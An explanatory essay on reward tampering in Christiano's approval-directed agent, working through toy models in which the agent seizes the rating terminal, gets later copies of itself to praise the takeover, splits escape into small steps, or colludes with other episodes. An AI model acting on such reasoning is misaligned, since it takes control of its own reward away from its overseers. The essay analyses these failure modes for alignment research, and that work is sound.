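# Reward tampering and self-fulfilling prophecies in agents that model their own future reward-giving

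## What is reward tampering, and what kind of agent is at issue?

Reward tampering is a failure in which an artificial agent changes the process that produces its reward or ratings instead of doing what its designers meant to reward. Most writing on the subject concerns agents that try to collect as much reward as they can, and controlling the source of the reward would obviously help them do that. A less familiar case is an agent that predicts how a person will rate each possible action and then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Ratings may arrive after the action. If the agent expects that by then it will control the ratings and will approve of having taken control, this expectation can help bring the takeover about. The idea comes from a 2014 proposal by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), and from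 the discussion that followed.

### Reward and the process behind it

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward at each step, and tries to maximize the total. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) call the machinery that delivers the reward the reward process. It typically includes a program that turns information about the world into a number (the reward function), a way to collect the data the program needs, and sometimes a channel through which a user can update the program. They distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, which is what the process actually sends to the agent.

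Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. At each moment the reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there, so two diamonds and one rock give a reward of 1. If the agent pushes in another diamond, it raises the reward to 2 by doing the task. But if the program that computes the reward runs on a computer within the agent's reach, the agent could instead rewrite the program so that rocks count in its favour. Such a rewrite is reward tampering. It raises the observed reward without moving any diamonds, and the reward no longer measures how well the task is going.

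An agent can also earn unintended reward without interfering with the reward process. Suppose the designers wanted only large diamonds but forgot to specify that in the reward function. An agent that filled the goal area with diamond chips would be exploiting a badly written reward function. Everitt and colleagues call this gaming and exclude it from their definition of reward tampering, which covers only improper influence on the reward process itself. Blocking a user's correction to the reward function counts as tampering under this definition.

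Good reward functions are hard to write by hand, so engineers often train them on human feedback, which an agent can then tamper with too. In a hypothetical case from the same paper, a machine that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out that it can write its own update, replacing its reward function with one that always returns the maximum. Christiano's proposal raises a similar case, except that the agent gets hold of the terminal where a person enters ratings.

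The paper also defines precisely what it means for an agent to have a reason to tamper. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event in turn increases its observed reward. Under this definition, an agent that can increase its observed reward by tampering has an instrumental goal to do so, even if it has no desire for power.

### AIXI and its one-step version

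AIXI, devised by Marcus Hutter, is a mathematical model of an idealized reward-seeking agent. It considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to observations and rewards, gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions, and discards those that its experience contradicts. It then picks the action that leads to the highest expected total reward over all the steps up to some horizon. No real computer could run AIXI, but theorists use it to study what an agent would do if its intelligence were unlimited. The 2020 conference paper *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes AIXI as an optimal learner that nobody can direct to arbitrary tasks, because it eventually degenerates into hijacking its reward.

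One-step AIXI is AIXI with a horizon of one step, so it considers only the next reward. Suppose honest work gives a reward of 0.6 at every step, while a plan to seize the reward channel gives 0 at the first step and 1 at each of the next ten. Over eleven steps, the reward totals 6.6 for honest work and 10 for seizing the channel, so AIXI with an eleven-step horizon seizes the channel. One-step AIXI compares only the first rewards, 0.6 and 0, and keeps working. But one-step AIXI would seize the channel too if a single action could do so and deliver a reward of 1 immediately.

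Agents that optimise only the immediate reward or rating are called myopic agents, and the incomplete protection this gives is still a concern. In an interview with AXRP (2025), a podcast on AI safety research, David Lindner said that MONA, a recent training method that relies on an overseer's approval of each step, does not prevent all bad behaviour, because the agent can still have an incentive to seek high approval within a single step.

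*Embedded Agency* (2019) uses AIXI as a model of an agent that is separate from its environment, roughly as a person is separate from a video game. The paper contrasts it with an agent that is made of the same material as the world around it and so has to think about itself as part of that world. AIXI compares the results of its possible actions without needing a prior belief about which one it will take.

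### The approval-directed agent

Christiano's essay *Approval directed agents*, dated 1 December 2014 and published on Arbital, a website for explanations of mathematics and AI alignment, proposes an alternative to agents that pursue goals. In the essay, an agent called Arthur has a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A rating is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that measures how good an action is, and the essay also calls it approval. Arbital's later *Abstract approval-direction* states the rule as picking the action *a* that maximises V(*a*), the extent to which the human operator would, upon reflection, consider *a* a good action.

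Hugh judges actions here, whereas a designer of goal-directed agents would have to specify which outcomes are good. Arthur does something only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits how good his decisions can be. For example, Arthur would not play a brilliant chess move that Hugh could never appreciate. Christiano thought this limitation was acceptable because Hugh's role is mostly hypothetical. Arthur predicts what Hugh would conclude after long thought, perhaps with powerful computers and many assistants, so the actual Hugh doesn't have to do that thinking.

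He hoped that approval-directed agents would fail in milder ways. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from the people who would fix it, but an approval-directed agent whose overseer rates carelessly would merely act carelessly, and someone would notice. The Arbital essay adds that an overseer can approve changes to the agent's design, so early mistakes need not become permanent.

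Arthur is usually unsure how Hugh will rate his actions, so he compares their expected ratings. In the essay's example, he is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it will collapse, and he believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01. Arthur drives, accepting a 1 per cent chance of disaster for what may be a trivial gain. Suppose instead that Hugh treats needless caution as a small fault and gives it 0.995. Staying put then has an expected rating of 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.995, so Arthur stays put. His beliefs about the bridge are the same in both cases, but he acts differently because he expects different ratings. Here he is uncertain about what Hugh knows, but he could also be uncertain about who will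 enter the ratings.

### Three ways to define approval

A programmer who wants to build Arthur has to tell him what "Hugh's rating" refers to. Christiano considered three possibilities, ordered by how much the underlying technology helps.

The easiest version assumes a system that can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. The programmer asks it a question like "If Hugh understood the present situation and had a few hours to decide how good action *a* is on a scale from 0 to 1, what would he answer?" Arthur then takes the available action with the highest expected answer.

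A system at the other extreme can judge only perfectly precise statements, such as that a given algorithm returns a given output on a given input. The programmer then has to define Hugh's considered approval mathematically. Christiano had sketched such definitions elsewhere but was hesitant about them.

The remaining method is learning from examples. Here the system can only use example pairs of inputs and outputs to predict the output for a new input, so the programmer conveys what approval means by supplying real ratings of real actions. Christiano was less comfortable with this method and would not have used it where the stakes were high. It has turned out to be the closest to current practice. In a note he later added to the essay, he wrote that systems trained almost entirely by gradient descent, the method behind modern neural networks, resemble it most.

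Only learning from examples lets later events determine the right rating for an action. The question in ordinary language is about a hypothetical Hugh in the situation as it stands now, so somebody who breaks into the building next week and types numbers into a terminal does not change the right answer. Later events don't change the answer under a mathematical definition either, because they don't affect an algorithm's output on a given input. Arthur might get the answer wrong in either case, but no one can later change which answer is right. With learning from examples, the rating of today's action is whatever number is entered in the record, possibly tomorrow, because no separate definition determines what the rating should be.

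### How learning from examples works

Arthur keeps a probabilistic model of two sequences, his observations and the ratings that actions receive. Christiano wrote the rating of action *a* at time *T* as approval[*T*](*a*). Each round starts from what Arthur has observed so far and goes as follows.

1. Arthur chooses the action *a* for which his expectation of approval[*T*](*a*) is highest, and performs it.
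2. The clock moves on by one, and he records a new observation from his sensors.
3. Hugh may, if he likes, enter a rating. He can do so for any time *t*, including times long past, and for any action, including one that Arthur never took.
4. Arthur updates his model on whatever has come in, and the next round begins.

Hugh doesn't have to enter a rating, so most actions may never receive one, and Arthur has to act on his guess of what the rating would be. Any rating that does come is entered after the action, by whoever controls the rating process at that later time. According to the Arbital essay, a sufficiently clever Arthur eventually learns that approval[*T*](*a*) refers to whatever Hugh will retroactively enter.

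AIXI would respond to such knowledge by trying to influence what goes in. The essay asserts that Arthur "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments" and will simply act on his prediction of them. It then qualifies this claim in parentheses, noting that Arthur's choice depends on his predictions about himself, "since what Hugh does in the future depends on what Arthur does now."

To predict a rating that someone will enter next week, Arthur has to predict the state of the world next week, including who will be sitting at the terminal. That depends partly on what he does today, which he has not yet decided. So he needs a self-model, a part of his beliefs that predicts his own actions. Those predictions affect the ratings he expects, and the ratings he expects determine what he does.

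### The exchange about self-fulfilling prophecy

Christiano had already considered one such pitfall at the end of the essay, in which an outsider manages to enter false ratings. Arthur's behaviour might change as soon as Arthur expects those ratings to appear. In what Christiano called the most pathological case, that change might be what gives the outsider the opportunity to enter them, which would make Arthur's expectation a self-fulfilling prophecy.

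In the public discussion that followed the essay, a reader questioned the claim that Arthur would make no effort to manipulate the ratings. The reader argued that learning from examples looks very much like one-step AIXI. Arthur might believe that an action receives a rating of 1 if it leads to him taking over the terminal and giving himself full marks, and he would then presumably take that action. Christiano answered that an agent with a one-step horizon is much less worrying than full AIXI, but he conceded that the one-step agent's remaining faults also affect Arthur, and that retroactive ratings make them especially troubling. In the worst case, Arthur predicts that his future self will escape and enter ratings that favour escape, and he escapes because he acts on the ratings he predicts.

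The reader was not satisfied, partly because it was unclear what counts as a single step if one action can cut the terminal's connection immediately and then take as long as it needs to gain access. The reader also objected that if some argument would unhinge Hugh so much that he gave Arthur top marks on reading it, Arthur would surely show it to him, for essentially the same reason that one-step AIXI would. To make the disagreement precise, Christiano offered a toy case with two actions and four ratings, from which anyone can calculate what Arthur does. He also thought that attacks of this sort would be fairly easy to prevent.

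One question in the exchange was whether Arthur must already have some drive to take control before the prophecy can start. Christiano held that Arthur has no intrinsic incentive to take over and could create one only by believing that he will take over and reward himself for it. The other question was whether this problem differs from that of an agent wanting to maximise reward. The reader saw the same motive in Arthur and in one-step AIXI, whereas Christiano considered the self-fulfilling belief a separate problem.

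## How can a belief about one's own next action make itself true?

Christiano's toy case has two actions. NULL leaves the rating process alone, so Hugh keeps entering the ratings. HACK takes the process over, so the ratings come from "hacked Hugh", meaning whoever controls the terminal by then. This could be Hugh himself after some manipulation, an outsider, or Arthur. The only numbers that matter are the four ratings that Hugh and hacked Hugh would give to NULL and HACK.

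Christiano gave no values for them. He supposed only that Hugh rates NULL high and HACK low, and that hacked Hugh does the reverse. The values below are illustrative, and the calculations that use them, including the threshold formula, are not in his comment.

| Who enters the ratings | Rating of NULL | Rating of HACK |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Hacked Hugh | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Arthur may know the first row very well. The Arbital essay suggests that even a fairly weak reasoner could learn that Hugh tends to disapprove of actions that take control away from him. But that lesson doesn't help Arthur with the second row.

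### What Arthur compares

Actions that Arthur doesn't take can be rated too, so he can picture a record that will eventually hold one number for NULL and one for HACK, both entered by the same rater. He doesn't know which rater it will be. Let p be his probability that the hack happens. For simplicity, suppose that HACK always succeeds and that only Arthur can carry it out. Then p is also his probability that he will choose HACK, and it comes from his self-model.

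To predict each entry, he averages the two possible ratings of that action, giving Hugh's rating a weight of 1 − p and hacked Hugh's a weight of p:

Expected rating of NULL = (1 − p) × 0.8 + p × 0.1 = 0.8 − 0.7p

Expected rating of HACK = (1 − p) × 0.2 + p × 1.0 = 0.2 + 0.8p

Both lines contain the same p because Arthur forms one estimate of who will be at the terminal and uses it for both actions. This is unusual, because his choice decides whether there is a hack. A reward maximiser sets p to 0 when it considers NULL and to 1 when it considers HACK, so it compares 0.8 with 1.0 and hacks.

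Christiano explained this by separating two changes that come with choosing HACK. Arthur's action changes, which corresponds to moving across a row of the table, and his rater changes, which corresponds to moving down a column. Arthur counts only the first change when he compares his options. He treats who rates him as something he is unsure about, much as he treated the condition of the bridge in the earlier example. But his decision affects who rates him, whereas it has no effect on whether the bridge is sound.

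The formula in Christiano's comment mistakenly multiplies Hugh's ratings by P(hack) and hacked Hugh's ratings by P(no hack). The lines above swap the two probabilities, because Christiano went on to write that Arthur hacks if and only if P(hack) is high enough, and the printed formula gives the opposite result. Under the printed formula, with the numbers in the table, an Arthur who is certain he won't hack would compare 0.1 for NULL with 1.0 for HACK, and so hack. He would leave the terminal alone only if p were above 0.6.

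### The threshold

Let A be the amount by which Hugh prefers NULL to HACK, and B the amount by which hacked Hugh prefers HACK to NULL. Here A is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and B is 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9. With probability 1 − p the rater is Hugh and HACK loses by A. With probability p the rater is hacked Hugh and HACK wins by B. The expected advantage of HACK is therefore

pB − (1 − p)A = p(A + B) − A.

If A + B is positive, this advantage is above zero exactly when

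p > A / (A + B).

With these numbers the threshold is 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4. The next table gives Arthur's expectations at several values of p.

| p | Expected rating of NULL | Expected rating of HACK | Arthur's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | NULL |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.44 | NULL |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.52 | tie |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.60 | HACK |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | HACK |

Suppose one version of Arthur thinks he will hack with probability p = 0.3 and another thinks he will with p = 0.5. Even if they agree about everything else, including Hugh, the terminal and how each rater would judge each action, this difference is enough to make one of them leave the terminal alone and the other seize it.

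Hugh can raise the threshold by making his own preference stronger, but only so far. If he rated HACK at 0.7, almost as high as NULL, A and the threshold would both fall to 0.1. If he rated NULL at 1 and HACK at 0, the threshold would rise to about 0.53. A hacked Hugh who also used the whole scale would bring it back to 0.5, and Hugh could not raise it again. If the terminal accepted any number and hacked Hugh entered 100 for HACK, the threshold in the original example would drop to about 0.006, so Arthur would hack even if he thought there was only a 1 per cent chance that he would.

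### Beliefs that survive the action

Suppose Arthur is certain that he won't hack, so p = 0. He expects 0.8 for NULL and 0.2 for HACK, so he chooses NULL. If he is instead certain that he will hack, so p = 1, he expects 0.1 for NULL and 1.0 for HACK, and he chooses HACK. Both beliefs are fixed points, meaning that each leads Arthur to take the action that makes it correct.

Most beliefs between p = 0 and p = 1 do not make themselves true. At p = 0.3 Arthur always chooses NULL, so his estimate was too high, and at p = 0.5 he always chooses HACK, so it was too low. The exception is p = 0.4, where the two actions tie. If Arthur broke the tie at random and chose HACK 40 per cent of the time, his belief would be accurate.

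Letting Arthur think before he acts shows that this third fixed point is fragile. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt, 2019) discusses rules for revising beliefs about one's own choice during deliberation. A rule that "seeks the good" raises the probability of an action when it looks better than what the agent currently expects, and leaves the probabilities alone when the options tie. For illustration, suppose Arthur uses a very simple rule of this kind. At each step, he compares the expected ratings and moves p halfway towards certainty of the better action. If he starts at 0.3, p goes to 0.15, then 0.075, and on towards 0. If he starts at 0.5, it goes to 0.75, then 0.875, and on towards 1.

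Arthur ends up certain of opposite things depending on whether he starts at 0.39 or 0.41, so 0.4 is an unstable fixed point. The other two fixed points are stable because a small doubt near either of them shrinks as he deliberates. At p = 0.05, for example, NULL leads by 0.765 to 0.24, and p falls back towards 0. The loop doesn't require this deliberation. If Arthur acts on his first estimate, he makes the same choice with less confidence.

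The ratings that arrive afterwards won't reveal a mistake either. If p starts at 0.5, Arthur hacks, and the hacked Hugh enters 1.0 for HACK and 0.1 for NULL. If p starts at 0.3, Arthur chooses NULL, and Hugh enters 0.8 for NULL and 0.2 for HACK. In both cases, the action Arthur took gets the higher recorded rating, as he predicted.

### The same structure in decision theory

Philosophers discussed this kind of belief before anyone applied it to approval-directed agents. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea of a ratifiable act, which *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms, 1990) informally describes as "one that is optimal if chosen". To test an act, the agent supposes that it will perform it, revises its beliefs about the world accordingly, and compares all the options again. The act is ratifiable if no other option now looks better. NULL and HACK are both ratifiable,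 because 0.8 is greater than 0.2 when p is 0, and 1.0 is greater than 0.1 when p is 1.

Skyrms describes a case called the Nice Demon, which has two ratifiable acts. A demon has predicted which of two acts a person will choose and has arranged to reward the person if the prediction is right. The reward is 1 for a correctly predicted first act, 2 for a correctly predicted second act, and nothing for a mismatch. The person begins 90 per cent sure that the demon predicted the first act. The expected rewards are 0.9 for the first act and 0.2 for the second, so the person chooses the first and receives 1. Someone who began confident enough that the demon had predicted the second act would have chosen it and received 2. By the threshold formula, with A = 1 and B = 2, the second act looks better once the probability that the demon predicted it is above one third.

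The demon makes its prediction before the person acts, so nothing the person does can alter it. Skyrms's definition assumes that states of the world are outside the agent's influence in this way. But HACK changes who Arthur's rater is. Arthur still calculates as though his action couldn't affect this, which is why his belief can help produce the situation it describes.

Arthur's knowledge of his own rule eliminates the beliefs between p = 0 and p = 1. Skyrms proves that if a decision-maker knows that she will maximise expected utility and knows which act she will choose whatever she learns in the meantime, she is already sure of choosing a ratifiable act. If she will learn nothing more, she must already be sure which act it will be. If Arthur applied his rule to himself in this way, he couldn't stay at 0.3, because he would see that at 0.3 he always picks NULL. But p = 0 and p = 1 each match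 the choice they lead to, so self-knowledge alone doesn't settle which he will believe.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Isaac Levi (2000) held that an agent has no degrees of belief about an act while deliberating about it, which would rule out p. James Joyce (2007) disagreed, arguing that a deliberating agent who regards herself as free need not match her beliefs about her own acts to her prior evidence, because those beliefs are new evidence about what she will do. It is hard to see how Arthur could deliberate without p, since in this example he cannot predict his rater without predicting his own choice. Joyce's view allows p, but it gives Arthur no obvious reason to prefer one self-supporting belief to the other.

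### Which belief wins?

Christiano thought it was hard to know what Arthur would do in this situation. He suggested that lower-level parts of the agent would have to resolve the ambiguity. The rule "take the action with the highest expected rating" determines an action only once p has a value.

Decision theorists have not agreed on how a rational agent should choose when several options are ratifiable, or when none is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as an open problem. It reports one proposal, by Dmitri Gallow (2020) and David Barnett (2022), that measures how ratifiable an act is by how far it beats the alternative, assuming the agent performs it. The agent should prefer the act with the larger margin. In Arthur's case the margin is A, or 0.6, for NULL and B, or 0.9, for HACK, so this rule would favour HACK.

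Jack Spencer (2023) objected that this rule sometimes forbids an option that the agent will in fact take, even though that option has the best prospects given what taking it reveals. The rule is a theory of rational choice and was not meant as a design for Arthur. Still, a programmer who wanted a principled tie-breaker could adopt it and end up with an agent that hacks, because hacked Hugh has the stronger preference.

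### What happens when the preferences change

The loop depends on A and B both being positive. Suppose the hack raises Hugh's ratings of both actions, but hacked Hugh still prefers NULL, giving it 1.0 and HACK 0.9. B is then −0.1. Hugh rates NULL higher whether or not he is hacked, so NULL has the higher expected rating however likely Arthur thinks he is to hack. Even if Arthur begins certain that he will hack, he expects 1.0 for NULL and 0.9 for HACK, and chooses NULL. The formula gives a threshold of 1.2, which no probability can reach, so there is no loop.

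If Hugh and hacked Hugh both prefer HACK, Arthur hacks whatever p is, so his prediction about himself makes no difference. The problem is then Hugh's own ratings.

In the reverse of the original case, Hugh prefers HACK and hacked Hugh prefers NULL. For example, Hugh might have asked for a test of the terminal's security, while an intruder who got in through the test would rather that Arthur had left no trace. Suppose Hugh gives 0.2 to NULL and 0.8 to HACK, and hacked Hugh gives 1.0 to NULL and 0.1 to HACK. A and B are now −0.6 and −0.9. The two actions still tie at p = 0.4, but HACK looks better below that point and NULL above it. So if Arthur is sure which action he will take, he takes the other one. There is therefore no stable pure answer, meaning no single action that Arthur can confidently expect of himself and then perform.

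Armendt works through the best-known problem of this type, Death in Damascus. A man learns that Death will come for him the next day in whichever city an appointment book names. The book was made up weeks earlier from very reliable predictions of where he will be. If he thinks it names Damascus, Aleppo looks safer. But once he expects to go to Aleppo, he has reason to think the book names Aleppo, and Damascus looks safer again. In the symmetric version, if he keeps raising the probability of going to whichever city looks safer, then under plausible assumptions he eventually reaches one half for each, where neither looks safer than the other.

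Arthur's reversed case also has a balance point, at 0.4, and whether he reaches it depends on how he revises his beliefs. If he follows the halfway rule from a start of 0.3, p jumps to 0.65, falls to 0.325, rises to about 0.66, and then keeps alternating between roughly one third and two thirds. Smaller and smaller revisions could bring him to 0.4. Each revision here pushes p towards the balance point, and the only difficulty is overshooting, whereas the balance point in the original example was unstable because each revision pushed p further away from it.

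Arthur could escape the contradiction by choosing HACK at random 40 per cent of the time and believing that he will do so. Skyrms warns against assuming that such an escape is always available. In his Mean Demon, a person whose act is correctly predicted loses 50 for one act and 100 for the other, and neither act is ratifiable. Randomising might help, but it might also reduce the payoff, or the demon might be able to predict its outcome. Arthur's rule is also to take the highest-rated action, with no provision for randomising.

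Systems that learn by trial and error face a related restriction. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues that, in environments whose rewards or dynamics depend on the agent's own policy, agents that learn values for actions can converge only to ratifiable policies. If the result carries over to the toy case, a learner could not settle on either pure action when the preferences are reversed. In the original example, the result would rule out neither NULL nor HACK, since both are ratifiable.

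### Conditions for the loop

For Arthur to hack because he expects to, several things have to be true together.

1. The rating of today's action is whatever somebody enters later, and the action can change who that somebody is.
2. Arthur predicts the ratings of both actions with a single p, and p includes his expectations about his own behaviour.
3. Hugh prefers NULL and hacked Hugh prefers HACK, so A and B are both positive.
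4. One action is enough to take over the rating process, and it is sufficiently likely to work.
5. At the moment of choice, p is above the threshold.

The fourth condition is stricter than it may look. The example assumed that HACK always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, and that a failed attempt leaves Hugh in charge. Then even if Arthur is sure he will try, he gives hacked Hugh a probability of only 0.3. He expects 0.59 for NULL and 0.44 for HACK, so believing that he will try leads him not to. With a success rate of 50 per cent, HACK becomes a fixed point again, but it is harder to reach because Arthur has to be more than 80 per cent sure that he will try before the probability of hacked Hugh rises above 0.4.

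## What happens when the agent's later self enters the ratings?

The toy case took as given hacked Hugh's ratings of 0.1 for NULL and 1.0 for HACK. That is reasonable if an outsider controls the terminal after the takeover, because Arthur can treat the ratings as facts about somebody else. But if Arthur controls the terminal, he will choose the ratings himself, by the same rule he uses for every other action. To predict how he would rate the takeover, he has to work out which ratings he would have a reason to enter.

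This is the worst case from Christiano's reply to the reader, and it can arise only because ratings may come late. Overseers have an ordinary reason to allow late ratings, since Hugh may learn next week that an action did more harm than he thought. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a related possibility that it labels speculative. An AI that cares about its rewards over a long period might help with a takeover because it expects the AIs that take over to reward it retroactively.

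### Entering a rating is also an action

The belief Christiano had in mind, shortened, is "I will reward myself if I (reward myself if I …)". Suppose Arthur could seize the terminal on Monday and then, on Tuesday, enter a high rating for having done so. If he is sure that he would enter it, seizing the terminal looks good on Monday.

By Tuesday, though, the rating for Monday's action is of no use to Arthur. He now wants the highest expected rating for Tuesday's action, which is typing a number into the terminal. He will type a high number only if he expects Wednesday's Arthur to rate him highly for it, and Wednesday's Arthur will act on the rating he expects from Thursday's. The same is true of every later self, so the regress has no end.

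An outsider at the terminal would stop this regress. He wants Arthur to escape and would enter high ratings for his own reasons, so Arthur wouldn't need to ask who will rate the outsider.

### A case with a last day

Suppose the regress has an end. In this made-up example, the whole system shuts down after Wednesday, so nobody rates what Arthur does that day.

If Arthur hacks on Monday, he has two options on Tuesday. If he chooses PRAISE, he enters 1.0 for HACK and 0.1 for NULL, like hacked Hugh in the toy case. If he chooses BLAME, he enters 0.2 for HACK and 0.8 for NULL, as Hugh would. On Wednesday he chooses between PRAISE and BLAME again, this time to rate what he did on Tuesday. PRAISE now means entering 1 for having praised and 0 for having blamed, and BLAME means the reverse.

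We can solve this by starting at the end, on Wednesday, when Arthur has no later self to please and no reason of his own to favour escape. He goes by his model's guess, as he does for any action that nobody rates, so his choice depends on how the model generalises from past ratings.

Arthur's model may extrapolate from Hugh's past ratings. Hugh disapproved of actions that took control away from him, and covering up such an action looks similar, so Arthur expects a higher rating for BLAME. He chooses BLAME on Wednesday, and on Tuesday he foresees this and chooses it too. So on Monday he expects 0.8 for NULL and 0.2 for HACK regardless of who is at the terminal, and he chooses NULL no matter how likely he thought he was to hack.

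But Arthur's model may have learned that whoever controls the terminal approves of actions that keep them in control. The record fits this equally well, because every rating in it came from Hugh, who approved of leaving himself in charge. If so, Arthur expects a higher rating for PRAISE on Wednesday, and he praises on both days. On Monday he then faces the same choice as in the toy case, with the same threshold of 0.4.

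Arthur's model might also predict the same rating for both options, so that a tie-breaking rule decides. If he tosses a coin on Wednesday, Tuesday's options also tie, and he tosses another. Monday's Arthur then expects that, half the time, his record after a hack would be a praising one. The average ratings are 0.45 for NULL and 0.60 for HACK, a much weaker preference for HACK than in the toy case, and the threshold rises to 0.8.

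| Wednesday's expectation | Choice on Wednesday and Tuesday | Expected ratings after a hack (NULL, HACK) | Threshold on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLAME gets more | BLAME | 0.8, 0.2 | None: always NULL |
| PRAISE gets more | PRAISE | 0.1, 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Tie, settled by coin toss | Either | 0.45, 0.60 | 0.8 |

A single condition covers all three rows. Let p be Monday's probability of a hack, as before, and let q be the probability that Tuesday's Arthur would praise it. The probability that Monday's actions end up with a praising record is p × q, and HACK has the higher expected rating only if p × q is above 0.4. If q is below 0.4, even an Arthur who is certain that he will hack prefers NULL.

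Adding more days doesn't weaken the influence of the last one. Each self makes the choice he expects the next self to make, so even with a hundred days, Tuesday's choice would still match the final guess. The selves don't need to be certain about each other's choices either. With ratings of 1 and 0, Arthur praises whenever he thinks his next self is more likely than not to praise.

### Without a last day

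When the system never shuts down, there is no final guess to start from. If every self who holds the terminal praises the one before, each expects praise for doing so and has no reason to stop. If every self would instead blame the one before, each expects a low rating for praising and has no reason to change. A pattern that switched from praise to blame on some day would be unstable, because the last self to praise would expect blame for it.

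"Always reward escape" and "never escape" are therefore both consistent policies, and Arthur's rule does not determine which one he follows. "Never escape" can be consistent for two reasons. Arthur may expect his later selves to blame him for escaping, or he may expect them to praise him but still be confident that he won't hack, so that Hugh stays at the terminal and the later selves' opinion never matters.

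The same problem affects a recent proposal for getting long-range forecasts from AI systems that care only about rewards they will receive soon. Arun's *Recursive forecasting* (2026) suggests breaking a distant question into a chain of shorter-range predictions. In August, the developers ask the system what it will predict in September about its October forecast of a November election. They reward the August answer by comparing it with the September answer, and the September answer by comparing it with the October forecast. In November, they compare the October forecast with the actual result.

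Arun considers this last comparison essential, because without it the system could make arbitrary predictions as long as they agreed with its later ones. The reward for the forecasters' last answer depends on the election result, a standard that none of them chose, while Arthur has no such standard.

It can also fail in a way that resembles Arthur's case. If the developers ask for a forecast of whether AIs will take over, the system may reason that those AIs would control the rewards afterwards, and give whatever answer they would reward. Taking the final measurement just before the takeover doesn't solve this, because rewards expected shortly afterwards could still sway the last forecast in the chain. Arun also warns that a bias shared by all the forecasters, such as optimism, can grow from link to link, either linearly or exponentially depending on how the developers score the predictions.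 Arthur would be vulnerable to a much smaller bias. If two ratings tie on the last day, the slightest lean towards PRAISE determines the outcome for every earlier day.

### How long is one step?

In the example, Arthur takes one action a day and receives one rating for each. The reader who questioned Christiano doubted that designers could rely on this division, because what counts as a step depends on the model that Arthur learns. What rating would that model predict for the reader's example, the action that first cuts the terminal's connection and later gains access?

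Past ratings may not settle what Arthur has learned to predict. Suppose they have always arrived within an hour. He may have learned to predict the number that somebody enters within the hour, in which case cutting the connection gains him nothing. But he may instead have learned to predict the first number that arrives, however late, which is equally consistent with past ratings. In that case, a takeover lasting a month fits within one step.

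Christiano replied that designers can make actions too small to contain a whole plan for seizing control. The problem would return if they wanted Arthur to choose between complete plans, but Christiano thought it would be easier to handle because they could watch the plan unfold and take other precautions.

Redwood Research gives some support to both sides. It considers a takeover through a single action "near impossible", which favours Christiano. But it defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, and an AI may be wrong or unsure about which actions that set includes. If the reward comes as soon as the AI has built one training environment, the AI probably has no time to disempower anyone first. If the AI treats its whole deployment as one episode, a takeover becomes a much more plausible way to get a high reward.

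Small actions protect less when ratings come late, because a later self can rate them all together. Suppose Arthur needs ten actions to seize the terminal, and the ratings for all ten come at the end. Arthur gives them, with praise, if he has succeeded, and Hugh gives them if he hasn't. For each action, Arthur estimates a 90 per cent chance that he will take it and that it will work. His chance of completing the plan is then 0.9^10, or about 0.35, which is below the threshold of 0.4, so he doesn't begin. At 95 per cent per action, the chance is about 0.60, so he begins.

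If the designers divided the plan into a hundred actions, Arthur would need more than 99 per cent confidence in each, so Christiano's remedy does make the loop harder to enter. But if Arthur is certain of every later step, he goes ahead however many there are. And if he is 90 per cent confident in each of ten actions, he would not start the plan, but he would complete it if he found the first two actions already done, because his chance of finishing would then be 0.43.

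### Why would a later self pay?

Tuesday's Arthur gives up nothing by praising Monday's Arthur, since a high number is as easy to type as a low one. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on agents that care only about immediate reward, describes a case in which the later self has to give up reward. An agent can press one of two buttons. STOP gives it 1 and ends the environment. DEFERENCE takes 1 from it and gives 10 to the agent of the previous episode. An agent that presses DEFERENCE is therefore 2 worse off than if it had pressed STOP, and the agent that benefits has already acted.

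*Open Problems with Myopia* gives one reason the agent might press DEFERENCE. The agent might be inside a simulation that its past self is running to decide whether to let it exist, in which case pressing DEFERENCE would improve its chances of existing. The past self might not need a simulation, since it could work out by reasoning which button its successor would press.

Another answer comes from a related example with one button, which gives the agent 1 now and takes 10 from the next agent. Agents in successive episodes reason alike, so each can treat its own choice as evidence of what its predecessor did. A typical agent ends up with −9 if they all press, because it gains 1 and loses 10, and with 0 if they all refrain. The agent may therefore refrain even though it can't affect its predecessor, which is known as superrationality. If agents reasoned this way in DEFERENCE, a typical agent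 would get 9, because each gives up 1 and receives 10.

An agent can also give up reward because it doesn't know where it is in the sequence. In a variant of the one-button case, pressing reduces the reward of every agent after step 1,000 by 10. An agent that assigns more than a 10 per cent chance to being one of them expects to lose more than it gains by pressing, even if it counts only its own immediate reward.

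A commenter on the essay argued that the usual training methods, which reinforce individual actions, teach reward-seeking agents to refuse deals that require such sacrifices. The commenter expected more collusion if developers instead selected among whole policies, for example by keeping the best-performing agents from a population.

Arthur's loop works without any of these reasons. Tuesday's Arthur praises because he expects a higher rating for praising, so an agent that would always press STOP could still belong to a chain that rewards escape. The argument about existence also gives Arthur no reason to sacrifice anything, because his rule puts no value on existing or on keeping the terminal. Training him to refuse sacrifices for other selves would therefore leave the chain intact.

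### Two ideas from economics

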